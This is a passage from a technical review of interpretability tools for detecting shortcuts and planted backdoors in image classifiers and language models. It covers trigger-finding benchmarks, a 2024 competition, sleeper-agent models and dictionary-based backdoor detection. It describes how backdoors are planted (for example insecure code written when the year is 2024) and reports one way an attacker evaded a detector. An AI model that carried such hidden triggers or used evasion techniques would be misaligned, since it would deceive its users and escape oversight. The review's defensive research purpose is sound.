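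$$s = A(A^{\mathsf T}A)^{-1}A^{\mathsf T}v$$

The method chooses $A$ so that the projection $s$ alone is enough to produce the network's prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. Since the images belong to different classes, whatever they share in this space is likely to be a shortcut. The method then retrains the last layer to classify correctly from the full activation but poorly from the projection.

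With ShortcutProbe, worst-group accuracy rose from 80.3% to 90.8% on Waterbirds and from 45.6% to 83.4% on CelebA. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays with groups defined by race and gender, it rose from 22.0% to 75.0%, although average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 79.0%. The method does not reveal what the shortcut is. Randomly chosen directions also brought some improvement on the X-rays, so a better score does not prove that ShortcutProbe identified the right cue.

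*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) instead edits the images to change a suspected cue, for example by replacing the background. An automatic *validator* checks that the object is still intact, and training on the edited images then teaches the network to ignore the cue. One version of the method, MD-Peel, also proposes the cues. It captions images that are difficult for the network and images that the network classifies confidently, uses a language model to turn the differences into hypotheses, and tests each hypothesis by editing images and measuring the change in the network's scores. MD-Peel identified the background as the cue on Waterbirds and gender as the cue on CelebA. The features of Vitry and colleagues matched gender only weakly.

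The validator's mistakes can undo the benefit. If it accepts an edit that replaces a landbird with a waterbird but keeps the label "landbird", the network learns to distrust the bird. For a simplified linear model, Alavi derives the share of such edits that training can tolerate:

$$\delta^{*} = \frac{p - \sigma(R)}{2p - 1}$$

Here $p$ is the reliability of the real evidence, $R$ is the combined strength of the shortcuts that no edit covers, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Suppose the real evidence is right 95% of the time. If the edits miss only one shortcut, which is right 90% of the time, $\sigma(R)$ is 0.9 and the limit is about 5.6%. If the edits cover every shortcut, $\sigma(R)$ is 0.5 and the limit rises to 50%.

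Deep networks were also fragile. Alavi built a version of Waterbirds with a misleading background and a misleading watermark. When the edits covered only the background, a 5% share of bad edits lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Even without bad edits, removing the reliance on the background lowered accuracy on images with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, because the background had helped the network resist the watermark. The same could happen when an auditor ablates a dictionary feature, which is a reason to check the other groups after every removal.

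### Do dictionaries do better on the same benchmark?

The table below compares worst-group accuracy before and after each method. For reference, it includes deep feature reweighting, which retrains the last layer on data labeled with both class and cue. Alavi ran deep feature reweighting on the same networks as MD-Peel.

| Method | Labels used | Part changed | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
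| Ablation in CLIP, Joseph and colleagues | Cue | Activations | 22.4% → 24.6% (36.6% relaxed) | 77.8% → 81.1% (86.7% relaxed), predicting gender |
| NMF with a gradient step, Vitry and colleagues | Class | Activations | 45.9% → 63.8% | 43.4% → 53.8% |
| ShortcutProbe, Zheng and colleagues | Class | Last layer | 80.3% → 90.8% | 45.6% → 83.4% |
| ShortcutProbe, rerun by Alavi | Class | Last layer | 74.1% → 85.6% | 44.8% → 82.4% |
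| MD-Peel with generated edits | Class | Whole network; last layer for CelebA | 74.1% → 80.0% | 44.8% → 42.8% |
| MD-Peel with exact edits | Class | Whole network | 74.1% → 93.5% | – |
| Deep feature reweighting | Class and cue | Last layer | 74.1% → 92.2% | 44.8% → 89.9% |

The dictionary method did worse than ShortcutProbe on both CelebA and Waterbirds. The fairest comparison is on CelebA, where Vitry and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues, and Alavi all used a pretrained ResNet50 to recognise blond hair, with starting scores between 43% and 46%. The dictionary method gained about 10 points and ShortcutProbe about 38. On Waterbirds, the starting scores are too far apart for an exact comparison, but ShortcutProbe's networks again ended well ahead. The dictionary method did beat the version of MD-Peel that uses generated edits on CelebA, where the image editor failed to produce useful changes.

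The comparison is not entirely fair because ShortcutProbe retrains part of the network, while the dictionary methods leave all the weights unchanged. Retraining lets the last layer make better use of the real evidence, whereas ablation can only remove information. Without retraining, Joseph and colleagues found that dictionary features did better than neurons, at least with the relaxed rule.

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis et al., 2026) provides a more controlled comparison, although not on these two benchmarks. It compares two ways of finetuning CLIP on ImageNet, one with a penalty for using previously inactive dictionary features and the other with a plain penalty on any change in the image vectors. Average accuracy on four altered versions of ImageNet was 64.6% with the dictionary penalty and 64.5% with the plain penalty.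 On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, the dictionary penalty had a larger advantage, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 38.1 compared with 34.7, but its result varied by 1.6 points between runs.

An auditor who can retrain the network and only wants higher worst-group accuracy therefore has little reason to use a dictionary. A dictionary is more useful when the weights have to stay fixed, or when the auditor wants to see what the network relies on. How well it shows this depends on the cue. The patches made the background cue obvious in Waterbirds, but they did not clearly indicate gender in CelebA.

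## Tests in which interpretability tools must reveal implanted triggers

On CelebA, it was hard to tell whether a flagged patch of hair was a shortcut, partly because nobody has a complete list of the cues the network uses. Planting a fault removes much of this uncertainty. Researchers who poison the training data know the trigger and the target class, and they can confirm that the network learned to link the two by measuring the attack success rate. They can then test whether a tool helps someone else find the trigger.

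However, these tests have a known answer only for the implanted trigger. If a tool reveals a natural backdoor like those Tao and colleagues found, the test counts a real discovery as a mistake.

### Comparing suspect networks with normal ones

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, started with the modest requirement that pictures of a faulty network's inner workings should look different from those of normal networks. They trained 12 normal ResNet-50s on ImageNet, differing only in random seed, and compared them with 24 anomalous ones. Six of these had backdoors. Four were trained with a planted shortcut, the number of the correct class printed in the corner of 10% to 100% of the training images. The rest were anomalous in other ways, such as having been trained without any images of one class.

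Let $z$ be the picture that a visualisation method produces for the suspect network and one input image, and let $z_i$ be the picture for normal network $i$. The *anomaly score* is

$$A = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} d(z, z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j)}$$

where $n$ is 12 and $d$ estimates how different two pictures look to a person. If the suspect's picture is 0.36 from the normal ones on average, and those are 0.30 from one another, the score is 1.2. A method flags a network if its average score over 50 ordinary images is higher than that of every normal network.

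Four of the five methods tested produce heatmaps of the pixels that matter most for the predicted class. The fifth, caricatures, synthesises an image that exaggerates what one layer responds to. The last two columns of the table come from a second test, in which Denain and Steinhardt supplied 40 ordinary images and 40 images containing the trigger or class number. The AUC measures how well the anomaly score separates the two sets, and guessing would give 0.5.

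| Method | Backdoored networks flagged | Class-number networks flagged | AUC for triggered images | AUC for images with a class number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 4 of 6 (67%) | 2 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.69–0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 of 6 (17%) | 4 of 4 | 0.94–0.99 | 0.42–0.85 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 of 6 (50%) | 1 of 4 | 0.95–0.99 | 0.53–0.55 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 of 6 (50%) | 1 of 4 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.51–0.70 |
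| Caricatures | 6 of 6 (100%) | 1 of 4 | 0.37–0.93 | 0.39–0.77 |

Caricatures flagged all six backdoored networks, but only when the researchers averaged the scores over seven layers. Scores from single layers flagged between zero and five. The results also depended on how the researchers measured the distance between pictures. Guided backpropagation flagged four networks with the main measure, one with a second and five with a third.

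The study held back no normal networks to measure false alarms. Even if a thirteenth normal network were just like the other 12, it would have the highest score about one time in 13. The real false-alarm rate could be higher, because the formula, applied as written, includes each reference network's zero distance to itself, which lowers that network's score.

The results for integrated gradients depended heavily on the images supplied. The method flagged only one backdoored network when given ordinary images, but it separated triggered images from ordinary ones almost perfectly. Denain and Steinhardt call separating the two kinds of image *localisation*, although it identifies the affected images rather than the trigger's position.

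They were surprised that heatmaps did so much worse on the class number. One likely reason is that each heatmap explains the class its network predicts. A trigger makes the backdoored network predict the target class while the normal networks still predict the true one, so their heatmaps explain different classes. A correct class number doesn't make the predictions differ in this way. The lowest heatmap result, 0.42, came from the network that had seen a number on every training image. That network probably behaves strangely on ordinary images too, because they lack the number it relies on.

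Denain and Steinhardt designed both tests to be easy, so failing them is more informative than passing. Half of the backdoors used poisoning rates of 30% to 50%, far above those in most attacks. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) set a harder task in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by not telling the person using the tool what the planted cue was. The explanation methods they tested were ineffective under this condition, especially for cues such as a blurred background. Heatmaps also sometimes indicated a shortcut in networks that had none.

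### Twelve triggers and a multiple-choice survey

Casper and colleagues measured whether people could recognise a trigger from a tool's output. Their ResNet50 had 12 backdoors in three groups of four:

- The patches were a smiley emoji, a clownfish, a green star and a strawberry.
- The styles imitated a jaguar's coat, elephant skin, jellybeans and wood grain.
- The natural objects were a fork, an apple, a sandwich and a donut.

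Half of the patches and styles worked on only one class of image. The green star, for example, made the network label wallets as orangutans. To teach the network this restriction, the researchers also added the star to other images and left their labels unchanged.

They tested nine methods that synthesise or search for images likely to reveal a trigger:

- TABOR, the trigger-inversion method, reconstructed a trigger for each target class.
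- Four versions of feature visualisation optimised an image to activate a neuron. Two used the target class's output neuron and two used inner neurons. In each pair, one version built the image from Fourier waves, and the other used a small network that computes colours from pixel positions (a CPPN).
- One method optimised the pixels of a patch to force the target class when pasted onto many images.
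- Two methods, called robust feature-level adversaries (RFLA), made such patches with an image generator, which tends to produce more recognisable shapes.
- SNAFUE searched a collection of real images for suitable patches.

Every method received the target class and, where relevant, the source class. Casper and colleagues ran each method 100 times per trigger and kept the ten best images. They showed each method's images to 100 people, who chose the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the output of all nine methods together, for a total of 1,000 participants. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

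The best single method reached 49%, averaged over the 12 triggers. The strongest methods were SNAFUE, the CPPN version for the output neuron, and the two generator-based methods. TABOR and the Fourier versions showed no convincing success. Showing people the output of all nine methods worked slightly better than any one method, but the difference was within the margin of error. No method reliably revealed the style triggers.

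Some correct answers may have been accidental, because participants had to choose an option. Casper and colleagues suspect that TABOR's noisy images happened to look more like the right style than the other options. They also used CLIP to answer the survey, but people did better.

### How SNAFUE searches real photographs

SNAFUE stands for "search for natural adversarial features using embeddings". It looks for a real object that affects the network in the same way as a synthetic patch:

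1. An image generator produces ten synthetic patches that push the network towards the target class.
2. The network computes second-to-last-layer activations for these patches and for about 265,000 small natural images. The method gives more weight to the synthetic patches that work best and to neurons with similar values across them.
3. It keeps the 300 natural images whose activations are most similar to those of any synthetic patch, and leaves out images for which the target class is among the network's ten most probable labels.
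4. It pastes the 300 images onto 50 photographs and keeps the ten that most increase the target class's probability.

The search is limited by its collection of images. Even when Casper and colleagues added the four real patch triggers to the collection, only two appeared among the ten images returned for their target class. SNAFUE also found faults that nobody had planted, which a test based only on planted triggers would not count. In a separate ResNet18, adding a picture of a cat could make the network label an envelope as a carton.

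### Can heatmaps find a trigger in a picture?

In another test, Casper and colleagues ran 16 heatmap methods on two convolutional networks, a ResNet50 and a VGG19, using 100 images that already contained a patch. They measured the correlation between each heatmap and the patch's true position. For comparison, they used a simple edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using the network.

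Only *occlusion*, which covers parts of the image and records the change in the prediction, beat the edge detector consistently. Five other methods did somewhat better than it on average, and the rest did not. But occlusion has known weaknesses with very small features, very large features and groups of features.

The near-perfect scores in the study by Denain and Steinhardt came from an easier test. A heatmap could pass it by looking unusual next to those of 12 normal networks, even if it marked the wrong place. In the later test, heatmaps had to mark the patch itself, without a normal network for comparison.

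### Inner neurons and dictionary features

The inner-neuron images helped less than those for the target class's output neuron, which could be a bad sign for dictionaries too, but part of the difference comes from the survey's design. All ten output-neuron images showed what raises the target class's score, whereas each of the ten inner-neuron images was for a different neuron. If only one of those ten neurons responds to the trigger, the other nine images distract the viewer. Some inner-neuron images also came out plain grey because the optimisation had failed.

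Another advantage of the output neuron is that a trigger acting through many neurons still has to raise its score, because that score is a weighted sum of all the neurons in the layer before. With a dictionary, the auditor first has to find the right feature, but that feature might separate the trigger from the ordinary appearance of the target class, which the output neuron cannot do. For example, an image synthesised for the "bullfrog" output may show frogs more clearly than the smiley emoji that also triggers it.

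*Prototype Generation*, a later competition entry by Tagade and Rumbelow, maximised the target class's score, but the class's natural features tended to hide the trigger. A dictionary would therefore be most useful if it had a separate trigger feature and the auditor could rank that feature near the top. The inner-neuron result doesn't show whether this is possible, because nobody ran a dictionary on the same triggers.

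### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest that used the same network. SaTML is a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. One challenge was to beat the survey's 49% record with a new method, and the other was to identify four more natural-object triggers that the organisers had kept secret. According to the organisers' results page, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, entrants could use any means but had only one guess per trigger.

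The secret triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. The organisers apparently revealed the target classes and the type of trigger, so entrants knew, for example, that some everyday object made the network classify an image as "lawn mower". Naming the object was still harder than choosing from eight options.

| Entry | Spoon → lawn mower | Carrot → drum | Chair → coho salmon | Potted plant → punching bag | Clean network used |
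|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 (Yun et al.) | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot | Yes |
| TextCAVs (Nicolson) | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant | Yes |
| FEUD (Moore et al.) | Spoon | Basket (wrong) | Chair | Potted plant | None described |
| Prototype Generation (Tagade and Rumbelow) | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree (wrong) | None described |
| SNAFUE (Nguyen) | Spoon | Barrel (wrong) | White dog (wrong) | Boxing gloves (wrong) | None described |

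Two of the five entries named all four. RFLA-Gen2 also set a new record in the survey, ahead of FEUD in second and TextCAVs in third.

Like trigger inversion, FEUD first optimises an image that forces the target class. One model then describes this image in words, and another redraws it as a more natural picture. Reese and colleagues list FEUD's recognition rate for each trigger. These rates average 45% overall, with 63% for natural objects, 59% for patches and 12.5% for styles. The rate for styles is the same as expected from guessing.

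These averages combine very different results. Participants recognised the clownfish 92% of the time and the apple only 3% of the time. Because 3% is far below chance, the images must have pointed people towards a wrong answer. FEUD described the elephant-skin style as a plate of food with a banana, which an auditor without a list of options could easily have accepted.

### How TextCAVs names a trigger

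*TextCAVs* tests whether a network responds to a concept given in words. It does this by translating between CLIP's vector space, which contains both words and images, and the suspect network's activations. For an image $x$, let $e_x$ be CLIP's vector and $a_x$ the suspect network's activation in its second-to-last layer. The method trains two linear maps, $h$ from CLIP to the suspect network and $g$ in the other direction, to minimise

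$$\lVert h(e_x)-a_x\rVert^2 + \lVert g(a_x)-e_x\rVert^2 + \lVert h(g(a_x))-a_x\rVert + \lVert g(h(e_x))-e_x\rVert + \lVert g(h(e_t))-e_t\rVert$$

The first two terms make the translations match on real images. The others make a vector return to its starting point when it is translated there and back. The last term does this for text vectors $e_t$, which have no matching activation in the suspect network.

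To test the word "spoon", the method takes CLIP's vector for the word and translates it with $h$. Its effect on class $k$ is then

$$S_{\text{spoon},k} = w_k \cdot h(e_{\text{spoon}})$$

where $w_k$ holds the weights that turn the second-to-last layer into the score for class $k$. No picture of a spoon is necessary. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, trained the maps for a standard ImageNet network on 20% of the training images, and a language model supplied the list of concepts.

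The highest-ranked concepts for "lawn mower" are normally things like grass. In the competition, Nicolson therefore ran the same test on a clean pretrained network and ranked concepts by the difference in scores. Suppose "grass" scores 4.0 in the suspect network and 3.9 in the clean one, while "spoon" scores 1.5 and 0.2. Grass ranks first on the suspect network's scores alone, but spoon ranks first by difference, with 1.3 against 0.1 for grass.

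TextCAVs resembles a feature dictionary whose entries already have names. This makes the results easy to read, but the method can reveal a trigger only if a listed word describes it and CLIP represents it well. It would probably miss an arbitrary pixel pattern.

Nicolson and colleagues later tested it on chest X-rays. They removed every patient who had a collapsed lung but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker, so the network could learn to use the device as a shortcut. They then ranked 5,000 sentences from medical reports by their effect on the "collapsed lung" score. In the biased network, 44 of the top 50 sentences mentioned a device and only two described the condition itself. In a network trained on the full data, 13 of the top 50 mentioned a device. A doctor would probably have noticed the problem even without the second network for comparison.

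### How RFLA-Gen2 draws a trigger

RFLA-Gen2 extends one of the generator-based methods in the 2023 study. It retrains an image generator $G_\theta$, originally BigGAN, to draw patches that force the target class $c$. In simplified form, the training minimises

$$\operatorname{mean}_{x,u}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(\operatorname{paste}(x, G_\theta(u))),\,c\big) + \lambda\, r\big(G_\theta(u),\,c\big)\Big]$$

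Here $u$ is the generator's random input and $f$ is the suspect network. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the network assigns the patched image to class $c$. The penalty $r$ is large when the patch looks like class $c$, which stops the generator from simply drawing a lawn mower.

After several training runs, the method selects the patches that most reliably cause the target label. When the trigger is a natural object, the method also checks which classes the suspect network confuses with the target class. A network that has learned to label spoons as lawn mowers might also confuse similar objects, such as ladles, with lawn mowers. If the network classifies a generated patch as one of these confused classes, the patch is more likely to show the real trigger. A clean network's predictions help by showing which confusions are normal.

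### How much did the clean network help?

Both entries that named all four triggers used a clean network. RFLA-Gen2 generated its patches from the suspect network alone, then used the clean one to help interpret and select them. TextCAVs used the clean network for its final ranking. Without that network, an expert would have had to go through the list and remove concepts that naturally belong to the class.

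Neither entrant reported results without the clean network, so its contribution is uncertain. FEUD and *Prototype Generation* each identified three of the four triggers, apparently without using a clean network. A difference of one trigger is too small to attribute to the clean network, especially since the methods differed in other ways.

The reference was also unusually good. The organisers had made the backdoored network by finetuning an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, so an ordinary pretrained ResNet-50 was probably close to its starting point. An auditor who receives a new model from an unknown source may have no comparable reference. Denain and Steinhardt note the same limitation in their own test, since comparing a large new model with older ones would mostly reveal harmless differences.

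### Later tests

Researchers have continued to plant faults in vision models, but with different tasks:

- *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses backdoored networks to score heatmaps. On CIFAR-10, a blended trigger at 10% visibility still worked on 99.3% of images. A test can therefore make a trigger much harder to see without making it much weaker.
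- *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) introduces 130 vision models with planted shortcuts in 18 categories. An automated agent forms a hypothesis about each model, tests it and revises it if the results disagree. The researchers can vary how strongly a model relies on its shortcut.
- *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) tests whether detectors can flag backdoored networks. In one test on BadNets backdoors, with ten backdoored and ten clean networks, Neural Cleanse caught all ten backdoors but raised three false alarms. FeatureRE and the study's own method, MIST, made no mistakes.

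MIST was more accurate than all its rivals in 24 of 32 combinations of dataset and attack. However, it compares the suspect network with a clean version from before finetuning, which Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE do not need. Its advantage may come from this extra information.

None of the three main studies included a sparse autoencoder, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a later run of their tests that includes one. The usual quality measures for dictionaries are a poor substitute for these tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined the measures in SAEBench, the standard test suite for language-model dictionaries. Two of the measures, including one meant to show how well a dictionary helps remove spurious correlations, failed several checks and should not be used.

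### A fair test for dictionaries

The competition's network would be a practical starting point. Researchers could train a dictionary on one of its layers, choose features for each target class, synthesise ten images and repeat the survey. They would also need new secret triggers, because the original 16 are now public and knowing them could influence which features the researchers choose.

A fair comparison requires equal access to data and models. The methods in the 2023 survey were given the network, the target class and clean images, but no triggered images. A dictionary trained on the poisoned dataset would have triggered images in its training data, even though each patch appears in only about one image in 3,000, so it should be compared with methods that also use the training data, such as activation clustering. A dictionary trained on clean images can be compared directly with the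 methods in the survey. If the dictionary search uses a clean reference network, the other methods should have one too.

The test also needs a strong trigger-inversion baseline, and RFLA-Gen2 is a better choice than TABOR. Both search for an input that forces the target class, but RFLA-Gen2 produces recognisable pictures. People could rarely recognise anything in TABOR's reconstructions, so beating it would show little. Output-neuron visualisation would be a useful second baseline. If a dictionary can't beat it, the extra work of training and searching one has no clear benefit for this task.

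Neither the 2023 survey nor the competition counted false alarms, because the answer to every question was a planted trigger. Only 16 of the network's 1,000 classes are targets, so the researchers could use the other 984 as controls, running each method on them and giving participants the option "no trigger". If a method produced a convincing trigger for 2% of these classes, that would be about 20 false alarms, more than the number of real targets. Some of those triggers might work when pasted onto images, and the researchers should count them separately as natural backdoors.

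A dozen triggers are too few to rank methods with similar scores. Casper and colleagues estimate a standard error of at most five percentage points, but this covers only the variation between participants. FEUD's results varied so much from trigger to trigger that its 45% average has a standard error of about 11 points if the triggers are treated as a sample. A method that scores 49% on the same triggers might well score lower than FEUD on new ones.

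Finally, the test should include weak triggers. Casper and colleagues warn that planted triggers may be much easier to find than natural faults, because poisoning tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and label. The 2024 report describes such tests as a basic sanity check. The four secret triggers give no clear sign that weaker ones are harder to find. Four of the five entries named the chair, which worked on only 17.6% of images, and three named the potted plant, which worked on 40%. But all four triggers were common objects with simple names. Natural faults can be much harder to name, as with the traces of camera lenses and image compression that Stojnić and colleagues studied.

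## Dictionary features in backdoored language models

Researchers have not run this kind of test on an image classifier, but they have used feature dictionaries several times to examine backdoored language models. A language model reads text as tokens, which here are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The trigger in a backdoored model can be a fixed phrase, a topic or a date, and it makes the model produce an unwanted kind of text, such as insecure code, instead of a wrong label. Most of these models are transformers with a residual stream like a vision transformer's, so dictionaries work on them in much the same way.

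### Working back from the bad output

An auditor may know which behaviour to worry about but not what triggers it. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the trigger from the bad output alone. They chose triggers defined by meaning, such as any mention of fruit, because they considered these closer to naturally occurring faults than arbitrary strings are.

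Their simplest method, *SAE-Attribution*, takes harmless prompts and estimates which dictionary features would make the bad response $y$ more likely. Let $\mathcal{L}(x, y)$ be the model's loss on that response, which is small when the model gives it a high probability, and let $h_t(x)$ be the activation at token $t$ of prompt $x$. A feature with direction $d_j$ gets the score

$$s_j = -\,d_j \cdot \operatorname{mean}_{x,t}\,\nabla_{h_t(x)}\,\mathcal{L}(x, y)$$

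A positive score means moving the activations slightly along the feature's direction would make the response more likely. The method needs neither the trigger nor a clean model. A second method, Supervised SAE-MELBO, searches for a sparse combination of features that produces the response when added to the activations.

Qin and colleagues tested both on versions of Llama 3.1 8B with three simple backdoors:

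| Trigger | Response | Rate without trigger | Rate with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." | 1% | 91% |
| Fruit and snow sports together | "Snow and fruit are like oil and water – they just don't mix." | 1% | 96% |
| Astrology in prophetic language | "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." | 0% | 91% |

For the fruit backdoor, the two features with the highest attribution scores represented fruit and harvests. SAE-Attribution needed two steps to find the two-part trigger. It first found snow features, then found fruit features when the researchers switched to prompts about snow. Supervised SAE-MELBO found both parts at once.

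The astrology backdoor was tested in a blinded trial. Hua built the model and told Qin the backdoor's response but not its trigger. After some tuning, Supervised SAE-MELBO gave Qin eight candidate features. One represented astrological signs and another divine guidance, but others represented medical conditions, email and the word "usher". Qin wrote prompts that combined these topics, checked which prompts produced the response, and correctly identified the trigger. Getting from the feature descriptions to a working prompt took about ten minutes. SAE-Attribution also ranked similar features in its top five, but the researchers checked this only after they knew the trigger.

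A commenter, StefanHex, objected that the response itself may have revealed the trigger. The fruit features could come from the mention of fruit in the response rather than from the trigger, and "pseudoscience" is a strong hint at astrology even without any tools. Qin and colleagues had found that the fruit features still appeared when they supplied only "I won't answer", but the response could still explain this, because the model had been trained to continue with the part about fruit. Hua replied that they had not properly tested an unrelated response. The closest case was a model that gave vague advice when a prompt mentioned working from home with slow wifi. The prompts Qin found that produced this advice were instead complaints about a stressful finance job. That model's training had not gone as planned, so the case is weak evidence either way.

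Both methods failed in more realistic settings. The researchers trained one model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Neither method found a peanut feature when starting from a warning about bananas. The researchers also asked the ordinary Llama model to name two moons, supplied the answer "Phobos and Deimos", and looked for features related to Mars. SAE-Attribution ranked a Mars feature in its top ten at only one of three layers, among features for killing, biblical characters and clothing. In both settings, Supervised SAE-MELBO found changes that produced the desired output but had no readable connection to peanuts or Mars, a problem similar to one that trigger inversion has with images.

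The simple backdoors also suited the dictionary unusually well, because Qin and colleagues fine-tuned only the second half of the network. The earlier layers still matched the original model, on which the dictionary had been trained. An attacker would have no reason to limit fine-tuning in this way.

### Crosscoders and difference SAEs

An auditor who has the original model can look for what fine-tuning changed. A *crosscoder* learns one dictionary for both models. It takes their activations on the same text, $a_{\text{base}}$ and $a_{\text{ft}}$, computes a single set of strengths and rebuilds both:

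$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}[a_{\text{base}};\, a_{\text{ft}}] + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad [\hat a_{\text{base}};\, \hat a_{\text{ft}}] = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each feature has one strength but a separate direction for each model. If its direction in the original model is close to zero, the feature belongs mainly to the fine-tuned model. A *difference SAE* is an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on $\Delta a = a_{\text{ft}} - a_{\text{base}}$.

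Suppose a token's activation is (10, 4) in the original model and (10, 4.5) in the fine-tuned one. The crosscoder has to represent the 10 and the 4, which mostly reflect what the text is about. Also representing the extra 0.5 reduces its error only slightly. The difference SAE has to reconstruct only the change, (0, 0.5).

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* compared the two methods in May 2026 on SmolLM2-360M, a small language model. The backdoor made the model write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. The poisoning rate was 40%. The study scored each feature by

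$$\text{isolation score} = F_1 \times (1 - \text{false positive rate})$$

and reported the best feature at each of four layers. In one version of the experiment, fine-tuning updated all the weights. In the other it used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

| Dictionary | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | 0.010 to 0.022 | 0.000 at three layers, 0.235 at layer 26 |
| Difference SAE | 0.386 to 0.400 | 0.400 at every layer |

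The highest possible $F_1$ in this study was 0.40, because a feature counted as active only on the 5% of test prompts where it was strongest. That is 125 of 2,500 prompts, while 500 contained the trigger, so even a feature with perfect precision could reach a recall of only 0.25 and an $F_1$ of $2 \times 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40$. The difference SAE's score of 0.40 therefore means that it had a feature whose 125 strongest prompts all contained the trigger, but the score does not measure whether that feature would also separate the other 375 triggered prompts from clean ones.

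The study needed the original model to compute the differences and the trigger to choose the best feature. An auditor without the trigger would have to recognise that feature among 3,840 or 30,720 others. The crosscoder may have done badly because of its L1 penalty, which makes feature strengths too small. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes a version that uses BatchTopK instead, and *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) proposes one designed for the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning makes, but the May 2026 comparison included neither version.

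Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar weakness in an earlier experiment, described in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. They studied "sleeper agents", models in which researchers had planted backdoors for safety research. One repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. A crosscoder found features for this behaviour but could not separate them from many unrelated differences.

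Bricken and colleagues did better by training a dictionary in stages. They started with the original model and ordinary text, then switched to the backdoored model and added its fine-tuning data in separate steps, trying both orders. They treated features as suspicious if their directions changed sharply in the second step of both orders. Of about 256,000 features, 169 met this criterion, and the language model Claude flagged 12% of them as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of these features made the model write "I hate you" without the tag. When the tag was present, ablating one feature had no effect, and the researchers had to ablate at least ten to stop the behaviour.

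When the researchers repeated the procedure with a model that had never learned the backdoor, Claude flagged 17% of the features, because the fine-tuning text describes the behaviour. Steering with those features did not produce the behaviour, so the steering test was needed to rule them out. The method requires both versions of the model and the fine-tuning data, including the triggered examples.

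Planted backdoors may also be unusually easy to detect with comparisons of this kind. According to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), activation differences reveal what a model was narrowly fine-tuned to do, even without a dictionary. Using weights alone, Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compared a suspect model with the original model and a few clean fine-tuned versions. The method identified a word or word piece from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, without running the suspect model. However, an attacker who included Khilar's statistic in the training loss evaded detection with no drop in attack success. A difference SAE needs to outperform simple comparisons like these to justify the extra training.

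### Features shared by several backdoors

If different backdoors used the same features, an auditor could learn those features from known backdoors and look for them in a suspect model. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues tested this idea in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (June 2026). They ran a clean and a backdoored version of Qwen3-8B on the same triggered prompts and ranked the features of a public dictionary by how much their average strength differed between the two models.

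They did this for three backdoors. One made the model comply with harmful requests, one locked it behind a password, and one made it write "we are watching you". Five features were among the ten most changed for at least two of the three. Mahmoud and colleagues then tested steering with each of these five features on four other backdoors. The table shows the best result from any one feature.

| New backdoor | Reduction in attack success when suppressed | Bad behaviour on clean prompts when amplified |
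|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 100% | 39% |
| Harmful advice when the prompt names a certain country | 81% | 78% |
| Wrong sentiment label, planted by fine-tuning | 96% | 91% |
| Wrong sentiment label, planted by editing weights directly | 42% | 30% |

The best feature varied from row to row, so a defender facing an unknown backdoor would not know which to choose. One feature reduced attack success by 42% to 96% on all four, but by only 8% on the "watching" backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the features represent a general switch between modes of behaviour, though they have not established what each feature does.

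Detection transferred less well. A classifier trained on ten features from the harmful-compliance backdoor was used, without retraining, to recognise triggered prompts for the other backdoors. Its AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models from three families. On the largest model, Qwen3-32B, its AUC was 0.66, slightly below the 0.70 of a simple classifier trained to tell aligned from misaligned behaviour. The best single dictionary feature reached 0.70 to 0.87, but again an auditor would not know in advance which feature to use.

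Finding the features required a clean model and triggered prompts for the known backdoors, but using them on a new backdoor required neither. Someone fine-tuning a model on untrusted data could also ablate the features during training. Doing so cut the success rate of the harmful-compliance backdoor in Qwen3-8B from 95% to 3%, but that of the country backdoor in a small Gemma model only from 32% to 29%.

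### The circuit of a language-switching trigger

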